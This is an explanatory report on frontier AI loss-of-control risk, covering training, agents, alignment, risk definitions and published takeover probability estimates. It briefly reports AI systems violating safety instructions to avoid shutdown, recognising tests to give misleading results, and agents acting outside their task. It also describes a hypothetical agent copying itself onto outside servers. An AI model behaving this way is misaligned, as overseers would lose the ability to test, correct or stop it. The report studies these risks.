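# Can humanity keep the risks of advanced AI under control? Risk, uncertainty and the limits of oversight

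## The question and the systems it concerns

Frontier AI commonly means the most capable artificial intelligence models at any given time, together with the products that companies build on them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and more than a billion people use conversational AI each week. The companies that develop frontier models, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

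Whether people can keep the risks of such systems under control depends partly on what the systems are. Engineers can usually explain a machine they designed, but frontier models are not designed in quite that sense, so it helps to start with how they are made.

### How a model is made

A programmer writes an ordinary program as a list of instructions and can say what each one is for. A frontier model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units that are loosely inspired by brain neurons and pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its *weight*. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next example.

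For a language model, the first stage, *pre-training*, uses mostly text. Developers gather it from the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and train the network to predict how each passage continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Learning to predict text can teach the network a lot, because the next line of a proof is hard to guess without knowing a good deal about proofs, and the same is true of court judgments and computer code. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not designed for a particular task.

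In *post-training*, developers often begin with examples of the kind of answer they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Sometimes the reward depends on the preferences of people who judge the answers. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Either way, the reward depends on something that somebody can check. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify.

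Reinforcement learning also produced the "reasoning" models that now dominate. These write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Developers can also read the written steps for signs that a model is misbehaving.

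Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers choose the data, the structure of the network and the rewards, then repeat one fairly simple adjustment using a vast amount of computing power. Afterwards, they run experiments to find out what they have made.

### From model to agent

A model on its own only turns input into output. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other computer systems. Developers make a model into an agent by wrapping it in software called scaffolding, which gives it a memory and access to tools such as a web browser or command line. The scaffolding then runs a loop. For example, when a user asks for a repair to a faulty program, the model generates a command to open a file, and the scaffolding opens it and returns the contents. The model then generates a change to the code, and the scaffolding runs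 the tests and returns the error message. This continues until the tests pass or the agent stops without succeeding. No person approves the steps unless someone has built in a checkpoint.

A chatbot's bad advice causes harm once somebody follows it, whereas an agent's bad decision may take effect before anyone has seen it. Agents have also been working on longer tasks. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

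Some of that work is now AI research itself. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported figures that OpenAI had released about its own staff. Experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, and several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents handled much of it. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. When agents worked on a task for four to eight hours and succeeded, a human had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases, and in the rest no one had. If this trend continues, it leads to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors.

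### Alignment

Developers grow a model rather than specify it, so they need some way of getting it to pursue the goals and respect the values they intend. This is the problem of *alignment*, which Pachocki divides in two. Goal alignment means that a system tries to do what someone has set it to do. Value alignment means that it holds to a set of general principles, and acts reasonably on them, when its instructions are unclear or conflicting or its situation is unfamiliar. He acknowledges that the two overlap, because carrying out a request properly requires some understanding of why the person made it.

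Pachocki describes two families of methods in practical use. In the first, developers write down how the model should behave, in a document that some of them call a constitution, and during reinforcement learning a grader (usually another AI) rewards actions that fit it. This works well on average but depends heavily on which cases the training covered. His example is a 2026 security incident in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions plainly outside their task. In the second family, developers shape the material a model learns from so that it behaves well more naturally. However, enough later training toward very hard objectives can turn the model's well-meaning reasoning into a justification for whatever achieves them.

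Both weaknesses concern *generalization*, which means applying learned behaviour to situations that were not in training. Developers cannot train a system on every situation, and more capable systems end up in stranger ones. A system should behave the same way whether or not it appears to be supervised, but this is especially hard to test. Pachocki says that OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra is much better aligned than its GPT‑5.6 Sol. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, though he also says that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general capability.

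### The kinds of catastrophic risk

Writers on AI risk sort the dangers in different ways. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) set out an influential early scheme that sorts them by cause: malicious people, competitive pressure, accidents in complex organisations, and AI systems that escape control. The *International AI Safety Report* uses three groups and the World Internet Conference uses five. Most of the risks in these schemes fall under four headings.

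- **Misuse:** people deliberately use AI to do great harm, for instance to design a pathogen or to attack a power grid.
- **Accidents:** an AI system fails, or the organisation running it makes a mistake, in a setting where failure is disastrous.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it.
- **Wider social harm:** damage builds up across a society as AI spreads through it, for example through mass unemployment, the erosion of shared facts, or the concentration of power in a few hands.

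This list leaves out competitive pressure, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as a separate source of risk. Competitive pressure makes all four worse, and this report discusses it below as part of the argument about control.

The rest of this report deals mainly with loss of control, though it is not the most visible risk. The World Internet Conference ranks misuse and crime, false information and threats to critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they already do measurable harm. It also notes that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. However, its evidence stops before December 2025, and much has happened since.

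This risk is singled out because the means of managing it may themselves fail. Society manages dangerous technology by testing it, watching it in use, and switching it off or repairing it when something goes wrong. Bad luck or bad maintenance can defeat these measures in a nuclear reactor, but an AI system might also defeat them by behaving more safely during a test than in use. The United Nations panel reports that in some laboratory cases AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and that leading systems are increasingly able to recognise a test and produce misleading results. Developers also use AI to grade and monitor AI, so a flaw that the systems share could weaken both the monitor and the system it checks. The most extreme outcome is an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people cannot stop them. When society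 misjudges most other risks, it can learn from the damage and tighten its rules, but it would not have that chance after a takeover.

### Who is asking in 2026

The debate over whether AI could escape human control is old, but for most of its history the companies building AI were not its most vocal participants. In September 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that warnings from inside the industry had revived it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay behind that report, called for *pacing*, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Pachocki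 had written six days earlier that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. That summer, before their leaders acted, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, by The Decoder's count, had signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means for a deliberate slowdown.

The communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but disputes that the industry should police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Suspicion of such warnings is reasonable, because describing a product as enormously dangerous also implies that it is enormously powerful. Still, a company gains little by announcing that it has not solved a safety problem in its product,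 and people with nothing to sell have reached similar views.

The United Nations panel is one such group, with 40 scientists and experts who serve independently of any government or company. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said in a release from the United Nations (2026) that AI capabilities "are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

William Leiss and Richard Smith take another approach, drawn from the study of risk in general, and apply to frontier AI the methods that governments use for hazards such as nuclear power. According to an early description of their book, they ask whether humanity can maintain "meaningful control" over increasingly capable systems. They trace a gradient along which AI moves from passive instrument to an actor capable of independent judgement. In the version due in spring 2027, *Treacherous Tech* (Leiss and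 Smith, 2027), they consider how likely each catastrophic risk is and how bad the outcome would be. They conclude that the risks are clearly unacceptable and that governments should impose an indefinite global pause on frontier AI. In their view, no benefit could justify even the remotest chance of human extinction. Their proposal goes well beyond anything Amodei or Pachocki proposes, and the disagreement is mostly about how to act on a probability that nobody knows.

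### The argument

Much of this concern rests on a single line of reasoning. Few of the people above state it in full, and not all of them would accept every step, but its parts recur in their writing. "Oversight" here means all the testing, monitoring, auditing and regulation that people use to find out what AI systems do and correct it.

1. Developers do not understand their systems well enough to predict what they will do.
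2. Competition punishes whoever slows down to learn more.
3. AI capabilities grow faster than oversight can adapt.
4. So, unless something changes, people will not keep the risks of advanced AI under control.

The first line of argument is about knowledge. Pachocki gives a version of it when he writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. The second is about incentives. The employees' letter describes pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The third compares two speeds, so it could hold even if oversight were improving steadily.

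The fourth line is a conditional forecast that people will not avoid disaster if developers and governments carry on as they are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or legally required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Someone who accepts all three premises can therefore agree with him that disaster is avoidable.

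## What risk means and how it differs from uncertainty

Amodei's objection to the cosmic dice is to one idea of risk, and specialists have never agreed on a single idea. Soon after its founding, the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. *The Words of Risk Analysis* quotes a talk in which the risk analyst Stanley Kaplan recalled that the committee gave up after four years. It suggested that each author define risk in their own way, as long as they explain their definition.

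The word "risk" has several meanings. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five common technical senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates most of them with smoking.

- An unwanted event that may or may not happen. Lung cancer is a risk for smokers.
- The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
- The probability of the event. The risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
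- The expected value of the event, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of its severity, such as the number of deaths.
- The fact that whoever is deciding knows the probabilities. Decision theorists call this a decision "under risk".

People arguing about AI use "risk" in several senses at once. The word means an event in "cyberattacks are an AI risk", a cause in "autonomous agents are a risk", and a probability in "the risk is ten per cent". Two sides can't settle whether the risk is large until they use the word in the same sense.

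### Hazard, harm and risk

A *hazard* is something able to cause harm, whether or not it is likely to. *Harm* is the damage itself, once it has happened. How much risk a hazard creates depends on how likely it is to do damage and how bad the damage would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The crossing is very risky in a rowboat and much less so in a large liner, though the ocean is the same. They write the relation as

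risk = hazard ÷ safeguards

Although nobody could calculate with this, it shows that adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. Kaplan and Garrick count simple awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road is safer than one who doesn't. "Danger" has no fixed meaning in everyday speech, so someone who calls AI dangerous may mean that it could do great harm, or that it probably will.

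Risk requires a possible loss as well as uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick imagine an heir waiting to learn whether a rich relative has left one million dollars or two. The heir is uncertain but faces no risk, since neither outcome is a loss.

Much of what developers publish about AI risk concerns hazards rather than risks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measured what models can do. A model's ability to help design a pathogen is a hazard, or source of risk. To estimate the risk itself, an analyst also has to ask who might use the model for that purpose, what else they would need, and what obstacles they would face.

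In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati borrow two further ideas from disaster planning. *Exposure* is the people and property within reach of a hazard, and *vulnerability* is how easily the hazard would harm them. People can't prevent an earthquake, but they can reduce exposure by building elsewhere and vulnerability by building stronger houses. An AI system that controls road traffic is risky mainly because its failures could kill people. A recommender system on a large social platform may do little harm to each user but reaches tens of millions, and a care robot may be risky because its users are frail.

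Engineers also distinguish between removing a hazard and guarding against it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a factory that works with inflammable materials can either replace them or keep them and install fire extinguishers. Engineers generally prefer replacement, because a hazard that still exists can do damage in ways nobody foresaw. Leiss and Smith's indefinite pause differs from Amodei's pacing in much the same way. The pause would keep more hazardous systems from existing, while pacing would allow them but leave more time to build safeguards.

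### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick wanted a definition that an analyst could work with. In their view, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible course of events gets a triplet of answers, consisting of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole list:

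*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

The table below gives the triplet for one case of loss of control and for an ordinary AI failure. The numbers are made up to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Scenario (*s*) | Probability within a year (*p*) | Deaths (*x*) | *p* × *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's research agent copies itself to outside servers and spreads into systems that run hospitals and power grids. Nobody can find and stop every copy. | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
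| An AI system that sorts emergency calls gives some urgent ones too low a priority. | 1 in 2 | 20 | 10 |

Multiplying probability by damage gives ten expected deaths in both rows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this product entered risk analysis through the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power, and is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. But after a bad year with the emergency system, a city can investigate, compensate the families and repair the software. The runaway agent will almost certainly kill nobody this year, but if it does kill people, repair may be impossible afterwards. Reducing the triplets to expected deaths loses the information needed to tell these situations apart.

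Kaplan and Garrick therefore reject the phrase "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability *and* consequence". TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, treats the expected value as one of several measures that an analyst can derive from the list of triplets. Another is the *risk curve*, which gives, for each amount of damage, the probability of at least that much. If the two scenarios in the table cannot both happen in the same year, the chance of at least 20 deaths is 0.50001. The chance of at least 21 drops to 0.00001 and stays there up to a million. This long flat part of the curve shows the small chance of enormous harm that worries people about loss of control, and the average alone does not show it.

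Damage can also be of several kinds, so Kaplan and Garrick allow *x* to be a list of quantities, such as lives and property. For an AI takeover, the list would have to include people's loss of any say over their future. An analyst who wants a single number must first decide how many deaths that loss is equivalent to, and readers can't see that decision from the number alone.

### Good surprises and other people's harm

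A company that follows international standards may encounter a different definition. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guideline known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation, good or bad, from what someone expected. The heir does face a risk under this definition, and so does a company whose new product may sell better than planned. The definition makes some sense because the same uncertainty could often either ruin a project or make it succeed, and managers have to weigh both possibilities.

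Touzet and colleagues note that many experts object to counting good surprises as risk. They also point out that ISO 31000 is mainly for organisations managing their own affairs, which is a more serious problem for AI. If a developer aims to release a model before its competitors, another month of safety testing counts as a risk, while harm to strangers counts only to the extent that it affects the company's aims. Touzet and colleagues prefer the definition in an older safety standard, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines risk the same way, as Zanotti and colleagues point out. ISO is revising ISO 31000 and had a committee draft by March 2026.

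The safety definition of risk is better suited to the question of whether people can control AI. Under this definition, risk is uncertainty about future outcomes, at least one of which is harmful. An analyst describes it by what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The benefits of AI still matter to any decision about it, but they should be assessed separately.

### Knight on what people can measure

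All these definitions require a probability, and sometimes nobody has a good one. The classic treatment of this problem is Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight argued that competition ought to eliminate profit if every business could calculate its odds, and that profit persists because businesses face a kind of uncertainty they cannot measure. He used "risk" for the measurable kind and "uncertainty" for the rest, so his distinction has nothing to do with harm.

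Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is reasoning, which gives the probabilities for a perfect die without anyone having to throw it. The second is counting past cases. An insurer can't work out by reasoning alone how many buildings will burn down in a city next year, but can count past fires. The third is estimation, as when a manufacturer considers whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can even express the estimate as a fraction, but there are too few similar decisions to show whether the fraction is right. People now call this third case *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty for which no well-founded probability is available.

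For Knight, measurable risks are manageable because people can group them. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of the champagne trade, in which some bottles always burst. No one knows which bottles will burst, but the proportion is steady, so the producer treats the loss as a cost like wages and adds it to the price. Insurance does the same for fires by pooling many buildings. An AI takeover can't be grouped in this way, because it has never happened, which leaves no cases to count, and there is only one human civilisation, which leaves nothing to pool the risk with.

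Knight thought there were "all gradations" between the insurer's cases and a completely unique judgment, and that probably every judgment has some basis for comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and says that probabilities are fully known only in textbook examples with fair dice and coins. Engineers treat the failure rate of a familiar component as known, which is a reasonable simplification because they have long records of it. They have much less reason to do so for a new type of component.

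Knight also made a concession that people who cite him on AI tend to omit. When someone faces a single isolated case, he wrote, they act on their best estimate whether or not the odds are measurable. People ordinarily don't treat a case as completely isolated, because gains and losses even out over a lifetime, but he made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. A decision that stakes everyone's life surely qualifies. His distinction between risk and uncertainty explains why no insurer can price an AI takeover, but it doesn't justify ignoring the best available estimate.

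### Chance, ignorance and three dice

Uncertainty can come from chance in the world or from lack of knowledge, which philosophers call *epistemic* uncertainty. Two stories about snakes show how easily people confuse these. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was perfectly safe, because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. They conclude that risk depends on what the observer knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who doesn't know whether a grass snake is poisonous. It isn't, so in ordinary speech this person is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning. Ordinary speech therefore treats risk as a fact about the snake. Both usages are workable, but they give different answers about a technology that nobody fully understands.

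Dice illustrate the difference. A player throwing a fair die knows the six possible results and that each has a probability of 1/6. The next throw depends only on chance, so studying the die further will not help to predict it.

Now suppose that the die may be biased and the player has no idea which way. The player still has no reason to favour any number, so the probability of a six on the first throw is again 1/6. The two dice are nevertheless very different to bet on. Take an extreme case in which a box holds six trick dice, each of which always lands on a single number, with a different number for each die. The player picks one die without looking. Kaplan and Garrick would find the probability of a six by averaging over the possible dice:

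*P*(six) = (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 0) = 1/6

Suppose a trick die always lands on the same number, and the player has no idea which. If the first throw is a six, the second will be too, so the player's chance of two sixes in a row is 1/6, compared with 1/36 for a fair die. The player's ignorance about the die links its throws, so bad results come in runs. Something similar can happen when a company runs one AI model in a million places. If the model has a hidden flaw, every copy shares it, so the failures will not be independent. Encouragingly, one throw of the trick die is enough to predict all the others, whereas throws of a fair die don't help predict later ones.

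Nobody has listed the faces of the last die. So far it has shown the numbers from one to six, but it may have other faces. More throws will show how often the known faces come up, but a face that comes up once in ten thousand throws could easily fail to appear in a thousand.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study raised this problem. They worried less about the accidents on its list than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts should add a row called "other" and give it a probability like the rest. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence about that row, since they know that nothing in it has happened yet.

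That evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts by treating every possible yearly frequency as equally plausible. After *n* years without an event, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). Sixty years without an event lower the chance to 1.6%, but three years lower it only to 20%, and most of that figure comes from the starting assumption. Highly capable AI agents have a short record, and the systems in it were weaker than those that will replace them. The "other" row also requires an estimate of the damage, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one for a scenario that no one has described.

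Kaplan and Garrick's second reply is stronger. They argued that every alternative to building reactors also has consequences nobody has thought of, so the possibility of surprises isn't enough to decide whether to build them. The same applies to pausing AI and building it, though the unforeseen consequences of one may be worse than those of the other.

AI has something in common with each of these dice. Developers usually have a language model pick its words partly at random, so the same request can, by chance, produce a harmless answer one day and a harmful one the next. Some other questions are like rolling a die of unknown bias, because testers can estimate the answer through repeated trials. To find out how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can ask it a thousand times and count the refusals.

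Most of the uncertainty about AI comes from a lack of knowledge. Touzet and colleagues trace it to the technology's short history, gaps in risk analysis, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and training methods that leave developers without a blueprint of what they have made. They expect this uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI this way. Zanotti and colleagues add that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Even when people can foresee a misuse, such as getting a chatbot to write malicious software, it is unclear how they could estimate its probability before the model is widely used.

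Loss of control over AI looks most like the die with unlisted faces, because we can't list every possible outcome. It is even harder to assess than the die because developers release new models every few months, so results from earlier models may not apply to current ones. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, so their behaviour in the laboratory may not represent their behaviour outside it.

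*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) concludes that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties rather than risks, because no one can calculate how likely or how bad the outcomes are. This is a fair warning to regulators who sort AI systems into neat risk categories, but it slightly understates what people know. People can know that some outcomes are more likely than others long before they can calculate the probabilities. Climate scientists, for example, cannot predict many details of a system as complex as the climate, but they know what is warming it and roughly what dangers follow.

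### Ellsberg's urns and degrees of belief

Most people treat known and unknown odds differently. The best-known demonstration is by the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg, and Futility Closet's *The Ellsberg Paradox* (2016) describes it plainly. One urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and a second holds black and white balls in a proportion the player isn't told. The player chooses an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it is the chosen colour.

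Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn for either colour. No single probability can explain this. Let *q* be the player's probability of drawing black from the second urn. A player who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think that *q* is less than 1/2. If the same player also prefers it when betting on white, they must think that 1 − *q* is less than 1/2, which would make *q* greater than 1/2.

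The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a set of rules for rational choice, and someone who obeys them always acts as if they had a definite probability for every event. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that many reasonable people do not want to obey these rules when information is poor, and that their choices are deliberate and orderly. Such people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimate. Many who want caution about AI seem to reason in the same way.

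Bayesian statisticians reply that a probability is only a measure of how strongly someone believes something, so nobody ever lacks one. Kaplan and Garrick show how to give such a number a definite meaning. If you draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is how confident you feel of drawing number 632 or lower. You can compare your confidence in anything else with that, including events that can happen only once. In their view, probability is needed precisely when data are lacking.

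The Bayesian also argues that a player has no good reason to pay extra to bet on the known urn. Before drawing from the second, unknown urn, the player can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If a share *b* of the balls is black, the chance of winning is ½*b* + ½(1 − *b*), which equals 1/2 whatever *b* is. The coin toss therefore turns the unknown urn into an even bet at no cost.

This is convincing for a single bet, but less so if the player can learn something first. Ten practice draws from the first urn, with the ball put back each time, would be a waste of effort. Ten from the second would show which colour is probably more common, and the player would then have a better than even chance of winning. Only the second urn is worth studying, even though the probability is 1/2 for both. Similarly, a probability about AI that rests on ignorance can be a sensible basis for action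 today and also a strong reason to find out more before betting heavily.

Kaplan and Garrick go too far, though, when they say that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk. This may be true of ideal reasoners, but people who study AI catastrophe read much the same evidence and estimate its risk very differently, so anyone who gives a number should also give the reasons for it.

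### When choices change the odds

Amodei rejects the comparison with dice because what the player wants has no effect on how any of these dice land. He grants that people can never reduce the risk of AI to exactly zero, but thinks the right choices could make it very small. The idea has a long history in economics. Knight's methods for dealing with uncertainty included "control of the future" as well as better prediction, and he thought knowledge was useful mainly because it gives control.

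Conditional probabilities make the idea more exact. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 2% if developers are careful and 20% if they are careless, and that they are equally likely to be either. The overall chance is then

*P*(disaster) = (0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 11%

An 11% estimate of the risk of disaster is compatible with the view that the outcome depends on us, because the estimate is partly a forecast of human behaviour. It combines a 2% risk if developers are careful with a 20% risk if they are not, giving each case an even chance. If developers have only a one in ten chance of being careful, the overall figure rises to 18.2%, although the technology hasn't changed. A single probability of disaster is therefore a poor guide for someone deciding what to do, who needs to compare the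 2% with the 20%.

The comparison must be about the effects of care, which can differ from what happens when people are careful. Developers might slow down only after something has alarmed them. Disaster could then be more common when they slow down, even if slowing down always helps. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home because they are more likely to be seriously ill.

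ISO defines a "control" as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, and its guideline warns that a control may not have the effect that people intend or assume. Adding more controls helps less than it seems to if one cause can defeat them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a billion. But if the valves are in the same factory hall, a single fire or maintenance mistake could disable all three. Similarly, if an AI monitor shares a flaw with the system it checks, that flaw could cause both to fail.

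The managed view also assumes that someone can make the choice. Suppose five companies are building powerful AI, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it is careful and a 10% chance if it is careless, independent of the others. If all five are careless, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%. That chance falls to 35% if one company becomes careful, and to 5% if all five do. Most of the improvement therefore depends on a decision that no single company can make. Amodei accepts that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI and that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and he asks for legislation as well as voluntary restraint.

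## Estimating the chance of losing control

AI has never taken over, so every published probability of a takeover rests on judgement rather than past frequency. Researchers have made estimates by asking one well-informed person, asking many people, splitting the event into steps and multiplying their probabilities, and modelling in detail how a disaster could unfold. The estimates range from almost zero to almost certain, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different things.

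### One person's judgement

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training models on human preferences. In September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Two months later, when he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the podcast host Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him how likely a takeover was within the next six to twelve months. Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and that the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private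 citizen. The figure in that headline is slightly more exact than his answer, which only compared 10% with 1%.

Christiano had given a longer-range figure a week earlier, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a different condition, that AI companies fail to take proactive steps. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but his definition requires only that AI systems be in charge and that no one be able to stop them.

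The two figures look inconsistent at first. If the risk stays at 10% a year, the chance of a takeover at some point in three years is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

Christiano's two figures aren't enough to tell whether he expects the yearly risk to rise, because they rest on different assumptions. The 10% is his overall estimate, which allows for the possibility that developers slow down, while the coin flip assumes that they don't. If the risk were 10% in the first year, it would have to rise to about 25% in each of the next two years to reach 50%. He may have had such a rise in mind, since he said that much of the risk lies further out. But a steady risk of 21% a year also adds up to about 50% over three years, and 21% would fit his remark that the risk at full speed is significantly more than 10%.

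He gave about a one in three chance of *superintelligence*, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. One third times one half is 17%, which is close to his estimate of the risk from a year at full speed. His short-term estimate therefore depends heavily on how soon he expects superintelligence, and someone who thinks it is ten years away could agree with everything else he says and still put next year's risk near zero.

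When Christiano put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, he warned that his numbers changed from day to day, often without any new evidence. Lists of such estimates usually omit these warnings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a list that runs from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, with Christiano at 46%. That 46% was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, in any way, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die because of a takeover at 11%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does caution that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader catastrophe.

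Other researchers have given similar figures for extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, who used to work at DeepMind, put it at one in three over ten years and said it depends on what people do next. These researchers know the technology well, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into safety research, so agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than it looks.

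### Surveys and tournaments

Surveying AI researchers in general reduces this problem. AI Impacts ran such a survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. In one version of the extinction question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. The question set no date, so nobody can convert the 5% into a yearly risk.

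Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The audience of a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times that of the AI researchers. The wording had changed slightly and AI had advanced since the AI researchers were surveyed, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also points to the obvious explanation that the audience was self-selected.

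In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) made forecasts, discussed them and revised them over four stages. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, the figure cited in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Even excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

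The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a panel repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and think tank researchers, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

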